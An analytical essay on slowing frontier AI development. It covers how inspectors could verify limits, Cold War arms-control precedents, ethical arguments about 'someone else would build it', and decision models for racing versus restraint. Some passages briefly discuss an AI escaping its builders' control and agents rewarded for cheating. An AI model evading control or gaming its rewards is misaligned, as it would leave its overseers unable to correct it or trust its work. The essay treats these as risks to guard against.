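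In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give up anything he wanted, and neither could inspect the other's command system. A limit on the pace of AI development would be harder to agree on because it would require much more, particularly of China, which would have to accept the limit while it was behind.

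### What could inspectors check?

Governments that agreed on a limit would need to know whether the other side was keeping to it. Inspectors could count chips, visit data centres or work inside the companies.

Counting advanced AI chips is feasible because only a few factories make them. Each factory could register the chips it makes, and inspectors could check whether a random sample were still at their registered locations. If 5% of a country's registered chips had gone missing, a check of 60 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 1% were missing, inspectors would need to check about 300 for the same chance, which is still manageable.

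But a register would miss undeclared chips. Roughly a million Nvidia chips may have reached China despite export controls, and a government that had obtained them secretly might not want to declare them. A secret project might need only a small fraction of that million. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, about 32,000 H100s, or about 3% of a million, could complete 10^26 operations in three months.

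Inspectors would learn more about how people use the chips by visiting data centres. Satellites can find a very large site from its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A site with the 32,000 chips in the example would use about 48 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary data centre, so inspectors would also need the right to visit undeclared sites.

Inspectors inside a data center could look at the connections between chips. Training usually links thousands of chips closely together, while answering customers' questions doesn't. Reinforcement learning makes the difference harder to see, because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks much like serving customers. Inspectors could also ask the developer to keep a detailed record of each training run, then repeat a small, randomly chosen part of it to check that the results match. This would give them good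 evidence about the runs they knew of, but they could still miss a small experiment that led to a much better algorithm, which might be short enough to send by email.

Evaluators inside a company could see what the other inspectors miss. They could talk to researchers, read the agents' records and check how much of the research AI was doing. They could also examine models before release. This matters because the losses Anthropic published included those of three models it had not released, the latest of which was well ahead of its best public model. Evaluators would be least useful against a company that moved its secret work to another building, or a government that ran its own project. They would also depend on staff being willing to talk.

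The greatest difficulty with sending evaluators abroad is espionage. An American who can check DeepSeek's algorithms can also copy them, and a Chinese evaluator at OpenAI could do the same. If better algorithms drive most progress, this access could be worth more than the chips. Governments might use evaluators from neutral countries, or let inspectors run agreed tests on a secure computer that reports only a pass or a fail. Both sides would have to trust that computer, so engineers from each could inspect it beforehand.

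These methods would work much better together. A country that cheated would have to obtain undeclared chips, hide the site and its power supply, and keep its researchers quiet. None of these is impossible for a determined government, but each would involve more people who could make a mistake or tell someone.

### Missiles and germs

Inspectors have checked agreements between enemies before. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each side had sent inspectors to watch the other destroy its share.

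The Soviet Union had built some of these missiles at a factory in Votkinsk, which continued to make a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. American inspectors therefore lived near the factory and checked departing vehicles that were large enough to carry a banned missile. They could also X-ray missile containers. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This is the closest Cold War equivalent of embedded evaluators, though the inspectors watched what came out of the factory and didn't need to learn how the missiles worked.

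The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty by testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The treaty had worked well while inspectors were on site, but it was much harder to sustain after they left.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, never had inspectors. Its members promised not to develop or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped lead the treaty, then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and they learned the programme's size only after a senior Soviet scientist defected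 in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

Inspections might not have been enough to stop it, because a laboratory that grows anthrax can look very much like one that makes vaccines. Missiles are easier to check for. They are large and no civilian factory needs one, so a single banned missile would have been proof of cheating. Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put companies' secrets at risk. AI companies could make the same objections to foreign evaluators.

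Inspectors can count chips and find large data centres, so checking a limit on the biggest AI training runs would be more like checking the missile treaty. Algorithms are closer to germs, because they are easy to hide and have many legitimate uses. As algorithms improve, a dangerous project needs fewer chips, which makes an AI agreement harder to check. A treaty that relied on counting chips would therefore need a limit that fell over time and inspectors who understood the research.

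A few hidden missiles would have changed little in 1987, because each side had thousands of other nuclear weapons. A hidden AI project could matter more, especially if the AI were helping to build its successor. Suppose two countries start with equally capable agents, and one cheats for six months before the other finds out. Suppose also that the length of the tasks the cheating country's agents can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months. By the end, its agents could do tasks 3.2 times as long as the honest country's if the honest country had stopped completely, and 1.8 times as long if it had only slowed to one doubling every seven months, the pace METR measured before the recent acceleration. A country that doubted its inspectors would therefore be safer under Amodei's speed limit than under a complete halt, although the limit would give safety researchers less time.

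## If rivals will not slow down, should a careful developer carry on?

On 6 December 2026, Amodei wrote on social media that the chance of China joining a pause was "very low", "but we should try", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He also wrote that American AI companies should not pause unless China does. If he is right about China, a developer that fears its own technology has to decide whether to keep building it.

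### The case for carrying on

People who favour carrying on usually argue that someone will build the technology anyway. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that regulation might slow American companies so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Mateusz, who writes for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes this and several similar warnings from the industry. Some politicians agree. In a House hearing transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), one member calls AI "the defining strategic asset of the 21st century" and says that America must lead in it.

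A careful developer at the frontier can also do things that it couldn't do from outside. Amodei calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. A company without such models would have to study the ones that others release, and OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the July attack. A leading company can set standards too, as Anthropic did with embedded evaluators. OpenAI would probably have paid less attention to a company that had stopped competing.

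The remaining reason to carry on is fear of who would win instead. Amodei wrote in January that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines a country that has the equivalent of 100 million geniuses in a data centre and could assign 10 million each to military strategy, weapons research and intelligence. A country without such AI, or even three years behind, might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also worries that AI could make a dictatorship permanent, because soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders and a fully automated drone army might not.

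The comparison with swordsmen is a reason not to stop for years, but it has little bearing on a pause of a few months. If Chinese models are nine months behind and keep their present speed, American developers would have to stop completely for 45 months to fall three years behind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, it is unclear why the United States could still control it.

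The problem with the argument about a careful leader is that almost any developer can believe it. OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google to develop AI safely, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety. Each group had a plausible reason, but the result was three frontier developers where there might have been one. The argument is also convenient for whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was boasting of a $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares. It sold them in November, so it now also has to satisfy public shareholders.

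### Is "someone else would do it" a good excuse?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), long before anyone used it about AI. In his example, a scientist accepts a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, truthfully, that someone else would take the job. Most people would reject the same excuse from a hired killer, but it is hard to answer if we judge actions only by their consequences.

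Glover replies by considering more of the consequences. A scientist who refuses the job could spend the time on useful research that the replacement would not have done, and could campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job would make the work more respectable among colleagues, whereas refusing on principle makes it a little less respectable. Small effects like these can set off larger ones, as when a few people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too, and the price collapses.

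Glover admits that the excuse sometimes still holds, for instance if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and can't find other work. He thought a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell might matter enormously, but most people attract little attention. Jacob Coxon was not famous, but his resignation from Anthropic attracted a huge audience. The world would notice if a frontier developer closed its laboratory for the same reason.

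Glover is sceptical of what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, that evil may come into the world but not through me. He doesn't think people should refuse just to avoid taking part in evil themselves, because other people may suffer as a result. So if carrying on really does make a catastrophe less likely, his reasoning supports carrying on.

Glover is less forgiving of a related excuse, that one's own contribution is too small to matter. Suppose 100 bandits enter a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take all the food, and Glover holds each of them responsible for the loss of one lunch. By the same principle, if five developers together raise the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, each is responsible for two of those points.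 With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 160 million deaths per developer.

MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, is more sympathetic to people who would be replaced if they turned down a job. He describes an engineer who is considering a well-paid job at a petrochemical company and plans to donate much of her salary. If another engineer would otherwise take the job, she makes the climate worse only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than with her replacement. By the same reasoning, a careful developer makes the world more dangerous only if the total danger would be lower without it. MacAskill doesn't extend his defence to jobs such as contract killing, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might think that building superintelligence belongs in the same category.

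Frontier developers are also harder to replace than engineers. An oil company fills a vacancy, so the number of engineers stays the same. If Anthropic closed, its staff and chips would gradually move to its rivals, but there would be one fewer company in the race. In Gan's model, a third racing company adds 22 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, so it would have to cut the risk by that much just to make up for its own presence. (The model's companies are all equally careful, so it can't tell us whether an unusually careful one could do that.)

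Developers who predict that "someone will build it" also partly determine whether that comes true. In January Amodei thought nobody could realistically stop AI or even slow it much. By September he was proposing a slowdown, and the heads of several rival companies had endorsed the idea. They may never slow down, but a developer that calls the race inevitable makes it harder for anyone to try.

### The Manhattan Trap

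In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI as capable as people. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a national race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They start from its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

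One likely result is war, or at least a serious risk of it. Countries with nuclear weapons deter attacks because they can retaliate. If an American superintelligence could disable Chinese or Russian missiles, either government would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. The United States could hardly hide a project of that size. Rivals could keep up by stealing the research, but they would have more reason to attack if their spies couldn't get in. They might hold back if they expected to win the race themselves, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spare time for safety.

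A country that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built, and a system that could defeat every army in the world could presumably defeat that country's own. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage requires AI to improve suddenly, because rivals would otherwise catch up or intervene. Sudden improvement would leave researchers little time to check whether their methods of control still worked.

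Even a controllable superintelligence could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect, because the few people in charge of it would have as large an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. That would make a coup much easier. Amodei shares some of this worry, and in the passage that Axios quotes, he ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

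The argument is aimed at people who want a decisive advantage and is weaker against those who only want to avoid falling behind. A developer could also escape the trap by denying that superintelligence would be decisive. Mateusz notes that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far stronger, and thinks a race could end in something like the Cold War stand-off. But a developer that takes this view gives up the best reason to hurry, because coming second would then be survivable.

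Katzke and Futerman accept that racing can be rational. They describe a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the government holds back. If the government considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will build its own. They propose reducing the 20% through an agreement that both sides can check.

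They think this is possible because the two countries are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (This is the reading of their table that fits their text.) If p is the probability that the other country holds back, the expected value of holding back is 10p and that of racing is 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. That requires very little trust, but the threshold depends on how much a government would value winning alone. If it put that at 9 instead of 2, it would need to be more than 50% confident that the other country would hold back.

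### Could the threat of sabotage stop a race?

Two of the people Mateusz quotes in favour of speed later argued against a Manhattan Project for AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". In 2023 Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, wanted America to "move fastest on the technology". They argued against the project in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper they wrote with Dan Hendrycks, the AI safety researcher who wrote about the four dangers of AI.

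Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. A worried government might start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack data centres or their power supply with malware and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since every government would know this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend that governments make these threats clear in advance, to avoid misunderstandings, and build large data centres away from cities.

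Critics, including analysts at the think tank RAND, replied that this is much less stable than nuclear deterrence. A government can wait for a nuclear attack, which it can't fail to notice, and then retaliate. To stop a rival from building a superintelligence, it would have to strike first, based on a guess about how close the rival was. It might strike too early and start a war over an ordinary training run, or strike too late and not get another chance.

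Sabotage might also gain very little time. A company can keep copies of its models elsewhere, and an attack would not erase an algorithm that hundreds of researchers already know. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by putting more effort into a secret weapons programme.

The more convincingly a country promises itself a decisive victory, the more reason it gives others to attack. Suppose a government sees a 60% chance that a rival's project will leave it defenceless. A strike would halve that to 30%, but would carry a 20% chance of a ruinous war. The government's chance of coming through safely is then 40% if it waits and 56% (0.8 × 0.7) if it strikes. If it put the initial danger at only 20%, it would do better to wait, with an 80% chance of safety compared with 72%.

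Deterrence of this kind could discourage a race between countries, but it would do little about the race between companies. China has no particular reason to care whether OpenAI or Anthropic finishes first, and neither company will use force against the other.

### When is racing worth the risk?

The arguments for and against racing pull in opposite directions, so it helps to put numbers on them. Suppose a safe win for us is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth v. Racing gives us an 80% chance of winning, and restraint gives us 50%. Restraint carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and racing carries a risk r. The two choices are then worth

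racing: (1 − r)(0.8 + 0.2v)

restraint: 0.9(0.5 + 0.5v)

Racing is better only if

r < 1 − 0.9(0.5 + 0.5v)/(0.8 + 0.2v)

If a rival's win is worth nothing to us, racing is better as long as the risk from racing is below about 44%. The limit falls to 25% if a rival's win is worth half as much as ours, and to 16% if it is worth 80% as much. The next table shows these limits and how they change if restraint reduces our chance of winning by less than we assumed, or is more dangerous than we assumed.

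| Value of a rival's safe win (v) | Original assumptions | Restraint leaves us a 70% chance of winning | Restraint carries a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 21% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 15% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 12% | 34% |

People dispute all of these inputs, and v may be the most contentious. Amodei would presumably give a Chinese victory a low value, because he fears permanent repression. Someone who thought such a regime worse than extinction would make v negative. But an American developer's closest rival is usually another American developer. Few people at Anthropic would say that a safe win by OpenAI was worth nothing, and if v is 1, racing makes sense only when it is no more dangerous than restraint. A company can't fairly use the value of beating China to justify racing against another American developer.

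The chances of winning are almost as uncertain. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* contrasts the $650 billion that four American companies plan to spend in one year with the $53 billion that Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years. It also argues that China is taking a different approach to AI. If China is too far behind to win, or isn't trying to win the same race, restraint lowers America's chances by much less than 30 points.

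The 10% risk from restraint is probably too low if a rival carries on regardless, since nobody can make a rival careful by example alone. A higher risk from restraint favours racing, as the last column shows. But in Gan's model, one company's restraint reduces the risk from 75% to 57%, partly because the others slow down a little. With those figures and v at 0.5, racing would be better only if its risk were below 64%. Its risk is 75%, so the lone careful company is right to slow down. With v at 0 the limit would be 73%, and slowing down would still be right, but only just. These figures come from a race between companies in which everyone faces great danger, and the answer could easily be different at lower levels of risk.

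Racing also carries risks other than loss of control. If war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home each had a 10% chance of ruining a national project that had survived so far, the project would have a 27% chance of ending badly (1 − 0.9³). This exceeds the 25% limit for v at 0.5, although none of the three dangers looks prohibitive by itself.

### Between racing and stopping

A developer can also go somewhat slower. Suppose that racing has a 30% risk of catastrophe, that every six months of safety work halves the risk, and that every month of delay costs three points of our chance of winning. With v at 0.5, the results are:

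| Delay | Chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% | 0.63 |
| 3 months | 71% | 21% | 0.67 |
| 6 months | 62% | 15% | 0.69 |
| 9 months | 53% | 11% | 0.68 |
| 12 months | 44% | 7.5% | 0.67 |

A delay of about six months is best here, but the exact length matters little, and even a year's delay is better than none. This assumes that researchers know how to use the time. If six months of work reduced the risk only from 30% to 28%, the delay would not be worthwhile.

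Anthropic has announced that it will wait 14 days before using new models to help build their successors, the Express Tribune reports. If Anthropic stopped all work for those 14 days, a rival that kept going at the recent rate of progress would gain about 9% in the length of task its agents can do. Anthropic should lose less ground than that, since its researchers can keep working with older models while they wait. The United States could use its lead over China to allow longer delays, but Anthropic has almost no lead over OpenAI.

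A developer can get around that difficulty by promising to slow down if others do. Katzke and Futerman call this a conditional commitment, and in a stag hunt it gives rivals the assurance they need to slow down too. It can work even in a prisoner's dilemma if each company can quickly see what the other is doing, because a company that speeds up will then find its rival speeding up too instead of staying cautious.

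But the promise has to be believable. Katzke and Futerman consider a public statement a weak commitment, because the only penalty for breaking it is some loss of reputation, and they doubt that any promise between governments would hold if a government's survival were threatened. They therefore rely on verification. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. Since he puts the chance of China's joining at "very low", he risks little by promising this. A promise would be more useful if it specified which competitors had to slow down, by how much, and what evidence would be enough.

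China also has reasons to doubt the offer. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that Amodei asked Washington in his September essay not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within two days. In December Amodei said that a joint pause was less realistic than a slowdown in which democracies restrict China through export and security measures, while China limits AI on its own because AI threatens the Communist Party. That would not require trust, but the Party would decide how much of a threat AI was, while American restrictions pushed it to catch up.

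A developer can share safety methods without any promise from its rivals. If a rival may win, the developer benefits when that rival knows how to monitor its agents or avoid rewarding them for cheating. In the 1960s, American officials publicly described the coded locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The locks made accidents less likely without making anyone's missiles more powerful. Some AI safety methods, however, also improve a model's abilities. Christiano and others developed training on human feedback partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots much more useful, which intensified the competition. A developer should therefore start by sharing methods that help people detect bad behaviour, such as tests and monitoring, and be more careful with those that also make models more capable.

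A developer can also hold back a finished model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, which could find more than ten thousand security flaws in supposedly secure networks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. This kept the model away from criminals but didn't slow work on the next one. The Council also mentions a report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers in the National Security Agency to carry out offensive cyber operations. Withholding a model from the public can leave its power with a company and a government, which is part of what Katzke and Futerman fear.

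Refusing particular uses, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, addresses that fear more directly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepts that democracies may need autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, as Ukraine might against Russia, but wants to ban their use at home. He also suggests that a court or a legal panel could hold an off switch for such weapons, to keep them from carrying out unlawful orders.
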